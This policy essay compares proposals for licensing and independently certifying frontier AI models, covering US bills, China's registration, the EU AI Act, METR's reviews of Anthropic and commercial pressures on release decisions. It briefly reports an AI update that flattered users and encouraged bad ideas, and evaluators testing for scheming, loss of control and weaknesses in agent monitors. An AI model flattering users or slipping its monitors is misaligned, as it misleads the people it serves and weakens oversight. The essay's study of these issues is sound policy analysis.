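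The agency's advantage comes from making one decision and keeping to it. If five developers applied with equally dangerous models, and the agency had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each one, at least one model would get through 41% of the time. The risk would be the same if there were no agency and each developer judged its own model with that error rate, or if a single developer applied to the agency five times. To reduce it, the agency would have to record why it refused the first application and hold later ones to the same standard.

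In practice, a licence would add the agency's judgement to the developer's. A dangerous model would then reach the public only if both made a mistake. With one agency decision covering all five developers, the 41% would fall to about 4%. This is a better estimate of what a licence might achieve than the 10% for a reviewer alone, if developers stay as careful when they know someone else will check their work.

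### Proposals for a US licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to regulate frontier models in particular: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly to other developers. It proposes safety standards, registration with the government and some means of enforcing the standards, and discusses a licence as one such means.

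*Certified Safe* set out a licensing procedure in 2024. The largest AI projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. The first approval would cover dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model during development.

Congress has considered weaker versions. In the previous U.S. Congress, a Senate bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and advanced chips. A 2025 Senate bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over any material requested, including a model's code, training data and parameters, or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The tests would look for dangers including "scheming behavior", loss of control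 and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would require developers to take part in the programme before deploying a model, but not to pass the tests.

The think tank Third Way published a fuller case for a licence in August 2026. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that developers should not be allowed to release a frontier model that fails a mandatory government review. Refusals would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the public, so the licence would include a staged release. Reviewers would also consult intelligence agencies, whose classified information might change the decision.

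Sexton suggests either CAISI or private verifiers licensed by the government could run the reviews. CAISI would have clear authority and easier access to secrets, but it might be slow, and the White House could interfere. It would need at least $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now. Sexton says the goal is not to give the government "a standing veto" over releases. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, because an agency that can keep a model off the market has a veto, even if each refusal is temporary and based on evidence.

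The main bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the government block models but would not require a licence to release them. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced it on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it, and the very largest developers would also have to keep a licensed private verifier, but nobody would have to approve the release.

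Instead, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

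The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the order took effect. After receiving the order, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly on fresh findings. These orders could cover internal use, modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Each violation could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

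Under this bill, Ferret's developer could publish its report and offer the model to everyone on the same day. The secretary could act only on evidence of a present or impending catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, complains that the government would see a lot "but still only act on large events". Sexton objects that neither the government nor a verifier has to decide before release whether the model should be blocked. Supporters can answer that emergency orders don't create a queue of models awaiting approval, and that they can reach a model still in development, which a licence covering only release could not. But the evidence that would justify an order may appear only after release, when it is too late to recall an open-weight model.

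Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

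Senate negotiators were discussing a broader power in September. They wanted a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and they wanted the government to be able to block some models it considered unsafe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers could challenge a refusal in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would move some of the burden of proof to the developer, but only when the secretary asked. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

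None of these proposals had become law by the autumn. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, reports Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still listed the bill as pending in committee. The Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told them that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. (Anthropic and OpenAI have legislative proposals of their own.)

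### China's registration system

China already requires something close to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in China, but not to research or internal use. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Registration is formally only a filing, but in practice a provider cannot launch until the regulator accepts it.

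The provider first tests its own model. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis for a national standard. The document lists 31 risks, including challenges to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last requirement is sensible for any licensing system, because it means the tests check for too much caution as well as too little.

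The provider sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the application to the national office. According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. A product that uses an already registered model needs only a simpler local registration, so the regulator does not have to retest the model for every app.

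The rules for generative AI set no deadline for a decision. The first services, including Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect, but later applicants waited longer. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that one company failed its first attempt without being given a clear explanation. It asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months. The regulator lists the services it approves but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

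China's experience shows that a government can require approval for hundreds of AI services while its AI industry keeps growing. It is weaker evidence that a government can judge catastrophic risk, because the tests mostly cover the content of answers, and the Chinese government can decide which answers are acceptable because it makes the rules on speech. Whether a model would help someone build a weapon is a question of fact that no agency can settle by decree.

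### The objection that licensing is infeasible

Two critiques from 2023 argue that licensing would fail however well Congress drafted the law. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that as models get cheaper to train, a government that wanted to keep them from anyone without a licence would have to monitor more and more computers. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, and that if most people relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them.

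In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues doubt that governments are ready to license AI systems. Officials would have to decide which systems need a licence, agree on tests that separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and hire people who could run those tests. The paper also warns of regulatory capture.

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a licence only has to delay wide access to a model's capabilities. If developers' efficiency triples every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. In the first year or two, few organisations could afford to build it, and the government could find them without monitoring everyone's computers. Software teams could use that time to fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. A licence would require the same delay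 from developers who would not choose it themselves.

The small number of frontier developers also eases the staffing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If each of the five released four models a year that needed review, CAISI would have 20 reviews. If it spent its whole budget on them, it would have $750,000 for each at present, or $5 million with Sexton's $100 million. An agency could address the lack of tests by starting with cybersecurity, where measurement is easiest, and writing special conditions for unfamiliar dangers, as the FAA does for unfamiliar aircraft.

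This reply is weakest for open-weight models from other countries. A US agency could stop an American company from selling access to an unlicensed foreign model, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading one. If the best of these models were six months behind the American frontier, a ten-month review would delay an American model until after anyone could download an equivalent. A licence can therefore delay public access to a capability by no more than the lead that licensed developers have over everyone else, and the agency has to decide well within that time.

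## The case for independent certifiers

A licensing agency would have to judge frontier models within a few months, relying on experts whom developers could hire away at higher pay. Supporters of independent certifiers want the government to write the standard and decide who may apply it, but leave most testing to outside organisations.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of the idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first proposed it in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each private regulator works out how to achieve it. Developers choose among the licensed regulators, so the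 regulators have a reason to look for cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can take away the licence of any that miss the target.

Amodei brought the idea into the American debate in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices, because the risks were too unclear to regulate directly. Amodei now argued that the risks had arrived, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed technical testing, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. A government agency could do the testing, or it could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it, an approach he called "regulatory markets".

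Suppose the company behind Ferret, the model that finds software flaws, had to go through such a system. The government would first accredit certifiers, checking their expertise, their owners and their ability to protect a dangerous model from theft. The company would then give its certifier the version of Ferret that doesn't refuse requests, along with the unedited results of its own tests, and let the certifier question its staff. The certifier would run further tests and compare its findings with the government's standard. It would send a full report to the company and the regulator, and publish a version without details that would help criminals or competitors. The law would also have to attach some consequence to a bad report, or the company could ignore it.

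Private certifiers have advantages over a single government agency. They can match the salaries developers offer. If one proves incompetent, the government can close it without halting every review. An official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons would also have to pressure people outside the government, who might refuse or go public.

However, the government can hold certifiers to an outcome only if it can observe that outcome. It can count car accidents, but AI catastrophes should be so rare that a careless certifier could have a perfect record for decades. If the target were at most one catastrophe per 1,000 approved models, the government would need about 3,000 approvals without a catastrophe to confirm with 95% confidence that certifiers were meeting it. At 20 approvals a year, that would take 150 years. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to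 check the certifiers' work directly. It could repeat a sample of their tests, or give them a model with a planted flaw to see whether they find it. These checks would also require experts, though perhaps fewer than testing every model would.

### Two proposals from June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for a federal law eight days apart. OpenAI's blueprint, dated 2 June, is the source of the deadline rule described in the previous section. Anthropic (2026) followed with its *Advanced AI Framework*.

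| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with the threshold left to policymakers | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three |
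| Who evaluates | CAISI, plus private assessors that CAISI certifies and an annual auditor | At least one independent evaluator, with a government agency possibly taking over later |
| When | Before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise | Regularly, starting within six months of the law, but not before every release |
| If the evaluation is not finished | The developer may release without penalty | The developer may face penalties |
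| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The evaluator's own review, including any disagreement with the developer |
| Power to block | None | Several options for lawmakers to choose from |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework |

OpenAI's plan would guarantee that an outside reviewer examined a model before its public release, provided CAISI finished in time, but the reviewer could only give advice. Anthropic's plan could let the government block a model, but would not require an independent review before each release. A law that combined OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's penalties would come close to a licence.

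OpenAI does propose one commercial penalty, which is to bar federal agencies from using a frontier system that has not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would therefore still have a reason to complete the evaluation, even if it had released its model after CAISI missed the deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests fixing the deadline rule by giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. It also criticises the plan to have CAISI develop its tests with the companies it will evaluate. Developers have knowledge that CAISI needs, but whoever defines the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. The institute therefore wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

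The annual audits OpenAI supports would check, among other things, whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A company with lax rules could pass this check, which is the gap discussed earlier. Illinois has already passed a law requiring independent verification of some safety disclosures. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, supports such audits on OpenAI's behalf but wants highly technical reviews left to federal experts.

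Anthropic's framework gives an evaluator a broader job than checking compliance. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish its view of the developer's reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions in the public version were justified. It would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential, but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including for the developer's conduct during the review.

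If lawmakers wanted a power to block models, Anthropic suggests that an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

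The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could also restrict models already in use. Only the fourth violation concerns what the model might do. The others concern whether anyone has evaluated it properly, so the agency could block a developer's next release because it gave its evaluator only two days and a demonstration account, without having to prove that the evaluated model was dangerous.

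Anthropic pairs these powers with safeguards against overreach, which lawmakers could combine as they liked. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, though it could issue temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for a fast court review. "Cabined discretion" would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

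Cabined discretion would make it hard for an official to invent a danger in order to punish a company, but it would also give the evaluator great influence. If the NSA learned that foreign hackers had bypassed Ferret's safeguards, the agency could not act on that knowledge until the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk. A lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act, so the choice of who appoints the evaluator matters a great deal.

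### Anthropic's October bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. In several respects, though, its provisions matched the weakest option in the framework or were even weaker.

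The framework had called for standards for evaluators and perhaps a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own fitness. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

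The grounds for blocking a model also narrowed. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. A developer would no longer risk a ban solely because its evaluator had too little access.

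The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

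Going to court was already one of the options in June, and a judge is a sensible check on an agency that might abuse its power. But requiring the department to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent is a problem, because by the time it can prove this, there may not be time for a trial.

The bill would also replace state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a law at least as strong as the framework. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said a law that displaces state rules should at least let federal rules change over time.

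Hashim does think the bill handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. He reads the rest as an attempt at self-protection by a company the government had already targeted. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, also describes a company on the defensive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

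In November, Amodei took a position closer to the June framework. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union already uses private certifiers for many products, and its AI Act extends this practice to some AI. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Depending on the product, the provider either does the assessment itself or uses a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

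AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure. A company whose software reads hospital scans will therefore usually need a notified body. The Act also lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers of most systems for these uses assess themselves, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs no outside approval. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications, and otherwise need a notified body.

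A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. This exception lets a system keep learning within limits already assessed, and it resembles the FAA's distinction between minor and major design changes. Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for the listed uses and five years for AI in regulated products.

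The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after the technical standards fell behind schedule. A certification system can't start without a written standard, and the standards for AI have taken longer to write than the law.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document new models and publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But even such a model doesn't need a notified body's approval. The European Commission supervises these developers directly, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them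 or order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception reflects a market for certifiers that hardly exists yet. As a result, a facial recognition system may need an outside certificate in Europe while Ferret would not, even though Ferret could do far more damage.

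### When the developer pays

A company that needs a certificate from a notified body may choose the body and pays for its work. Anthropic's October bill would likewise let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that writes a harsh one can still lose next year's contract. This pressure is worse in a market with few customers, since even an evaluator that worked equally for all five frontier developers would get a fifth of its income from each.

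Anthropic's framework calls a related danger "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. Suppose that five evaluators would wrongly approve a dangerous model 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30% of the time. If the developer knows which is most lenient and is free to choose it, the chance of a wrong approval is 30%. If the government assigns an evaluator at random, the chance falls to the average, 12.4%. If the government first excludes the two worst, the chance falls to 5.7%. Free choice also makes the market worse over time, because strict evaluators lose customers.

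A developer can shop for approval even if all the evaluators are equally good, by applying to one after another until one says yes. The EU tries to prevent this by requiring a provider that applies to a notified body to declare that it has not made the same application to another, and by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially where the stakes are high. Money could come from the government or a common fund that developers pay into. Evaluators might also have to disclose their investments, board seats and funding, and wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed. The Institute for Security and Technology also proposes rotating evaluators among clients, so that none depends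 on the same client for long.

Research on pollution audits provides good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

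The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The rechecks may have mattered most, and they depended on a measurement that a second person could repeat. Evaluators of AI models often have no such measurement. Random assignment also needs several evaluators who can do the same job. In October 2026 Anthropic was working with only three named evaluators, and an expert on biological weapons cannot simply replace an expert on sabotage by AI systems.

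### How METR reviews Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, has reviewed Anthropic repeatedly, and its work gives the clearest picture of what a certifier might do. It is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does get extensive free use of the companies' models. METR therefore avoids the problem of being paid by the companies it reviews, but it still depends on them for access.

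METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. It read unedited internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. It did further reviews in March and May 2026. In March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Reading a report about a safeguard cannot replace this kind of direct test. The same spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used the same assessment for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

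The review of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what an evaluator can do shortly before a release. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and could see its written reasoning. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly, but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary without payment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

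Anthropic's control over what METR publishes has varied as much as METR's access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which appeared on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions. Readers know this because METR disclosed the terms, but they might never have known that the review existed if Anthropic had used its veto.

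Anthropic began to offer outside evaluators better terms in October. In September, Amodei (2026) had promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. His reason, quoted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), was that Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that six people received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk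 analysis.

An evaluator with greater access sees more confidential information that it cannot publish. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which disagreed with the company on one important point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and state whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

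This is a sensible compromise, since publishing the secrets could speed up the race that worries METR. But it prevents outside experts from checking METR's reasoning, and the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

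Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. Experts on frontier models who have no friends at the companies would be hard to find, but METR could at least staff each review with people who don't have close ties there.

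Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who represents a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they cannot stop a release. In November, Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. If Congress required developers to admit evaluators, Anthropic could no longer withdraw the invitation, but METR would still need a regulator to act on its findings.

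## Whether a developer's own gate holds under commercial pressure

Anthropic decides for itself whether to release a model, even with METR's staff working inside the company. A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue, while other people would bear most of the harm from the release of a dangerous one.

### The incentive to release

Suppose a release would earn a company $100 million but has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million, so society should expect a net loss unless the company and its users together gain more than that. But if nobody can make the company pay more than $1 billion, its own expected loss is only $20 million. It expects to come out $80 million ahead, so it releases the product.

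If the $100 million is the only benefit counted, society should accept the release when the chance of disaster is below 0.5% ($100 million divided by $20 billion). The company profits at any chance below 10% ($100 million divided by $1 billion). When a model's chance of disaster is between those two figures, executives who care about safety have to act against their company's financial interest.

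Bankruptcy limits what a start-up can pay. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, could pay $20 billion, so for a company of that size the limit is more likely to come from the courts. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attackers used. If victims could prove who was responsible in only one case in twenty, the company's expected payment would again be $20 million, even with no cap.

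For the largest developers, $100 million is a small sum. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. The August rate is about $5.4 billion a month. If customers moved 5% of that spending to a rival because a model was late, Anthropic would lose about $270 million a month until they returned. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to keep up with each other.

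### Liability, approval and testing

Economists have long asked when the threat of lawsuits is enough to control a danger and when government should set rules beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims might fail to sue, and what each system costs to run.

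Developers know more about their models than a regulator does, which favours liability. Developers' limited ability to pay damages and the difficulty of tracing harm to a particular model favour regulation. Administrative costs could favour either. Courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator must also review harmless models, but there are few frontier models to review.

Shavell concludes that governments should directly regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. A regulator with imperfect information will get some requirements wrong, and a company that expects to avoid paying for some of the harm it causes will take too little care. When both are used,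 regulation sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to do more.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its mathematical model, a single developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. Greater novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects less predictable. In a very simple form of staged release, which the paper calls beta testing, the developer can first offer the algorithm to a small group of users and learn the side effects before deciding on a full release.

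Let *u* be the algorithm's usefulness, *φ*² the harm its side effects do to each household, and *N* the number of households. The developer suffers only as much harm as one household does, so it releases the algorithm whenever *φ*² ≤ *u*. Society benefits only if *φ*² ≤ *u*/(*N* + 1). In a country of a million households, the developer would tolerate about a million times more harm than it should. It also tests too rarely, because at moderate uncertainty it prefers to release to everybody at once.

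Guerreiro and his co-authors then compare remedies:

- **Approval alone:** A regulator that controls testing and blocks harmful algorithms prevents bad releases, but the developer still builds algorithms that are too risky. Approved algorithms can also do some harm, and the developer ignores most of it when choosing what to build.
- **Full liability:** If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it makes the right choices without further regulation.
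- **Liability up to the developer's revenue:** The developer withdraws an algorithm once a test has shown it to be too harmful, since damages would take all the profit. But it still takes too much risk earlier, when it chooses the design and decides whether to test.
- **Limited liability with compulsory testing:** The developer makes the right choices wherever testing is worthwhile. Where it is not, society loses the benefits of an immediate release, which are small if the test is short.

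The last result would appeal to anyone who shares Sacks's fear of queues, because the developer doesn't need approval. However, it depends on the test revealing the harm. A small trial would barely change the 2% risk in the earlier example, since a rare disaster probably wouldn't happen during the trial. If the developer were liable only up to its $100 million revenue, it would expect to pay $2 million and would release the model. Testing and liability could therefore work well for faults that show up in ordinary use, but they are a poor substitute for approval where the main danger is a rare catastrophe. The analysis also assumes a single developer, so it leaves out the fear of losing customers to a rival.

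### Three gates that failed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its release gate consisted of automated tests, a trial with a small share of users and hands-on checks by experienced testers. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the update, but some of the testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. ChatGPT began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days.

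In its review that May, OpenAI called the release a mistake. The company had no test for flattery, and it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the model's metrics were good. The case shows how commercial pressure can affect a release without anyone deciding to take a risk. People tend to like being flattered, so the flattery improved the scores OpenAI used to decide whether the update was ready.

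Google failed to disclose promptly how it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assessed their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it free to everyone, but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, until 16 April. It explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Nothing suggests that the model was dangerous, and Google said it had tested it, but for three weeks the public could use the model without being able to check that claim.

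Anthropic's failure lasted longer. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, according to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and nobody had objected because that would have required discovering it first. The company raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons but still rated it as low.

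There is no sign that Anthropic left the gap open to save money, but a company under pressure to release has less reason to search for faults in filters that seem to be working. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. His reaction is fair, so Anthropic's record may look worse than those of companies that disclose less.

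### Loosening the rules

A developer under commercial pressure can also change its rules instead of breaking them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

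That last promise helps less than it seems to. If every developer may drop to just above the least careful one, the whole industry's standards can fall almost as far as that company's. The clause would be safer if OpenAI needed an outsider to agree that the conditions held. (Its case for releasing Astra, discussed below, rested on Astra's own safeguards and did not use the clause.)

Anthropic's older policy contained a similar exception, and the company has also changed its rules shortly before they applied. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for that class of model, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since very few companies could stop a skilled and determined employee from stealing data, but Anthropic had written it and identified the problem just as the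 standard was about to apply.

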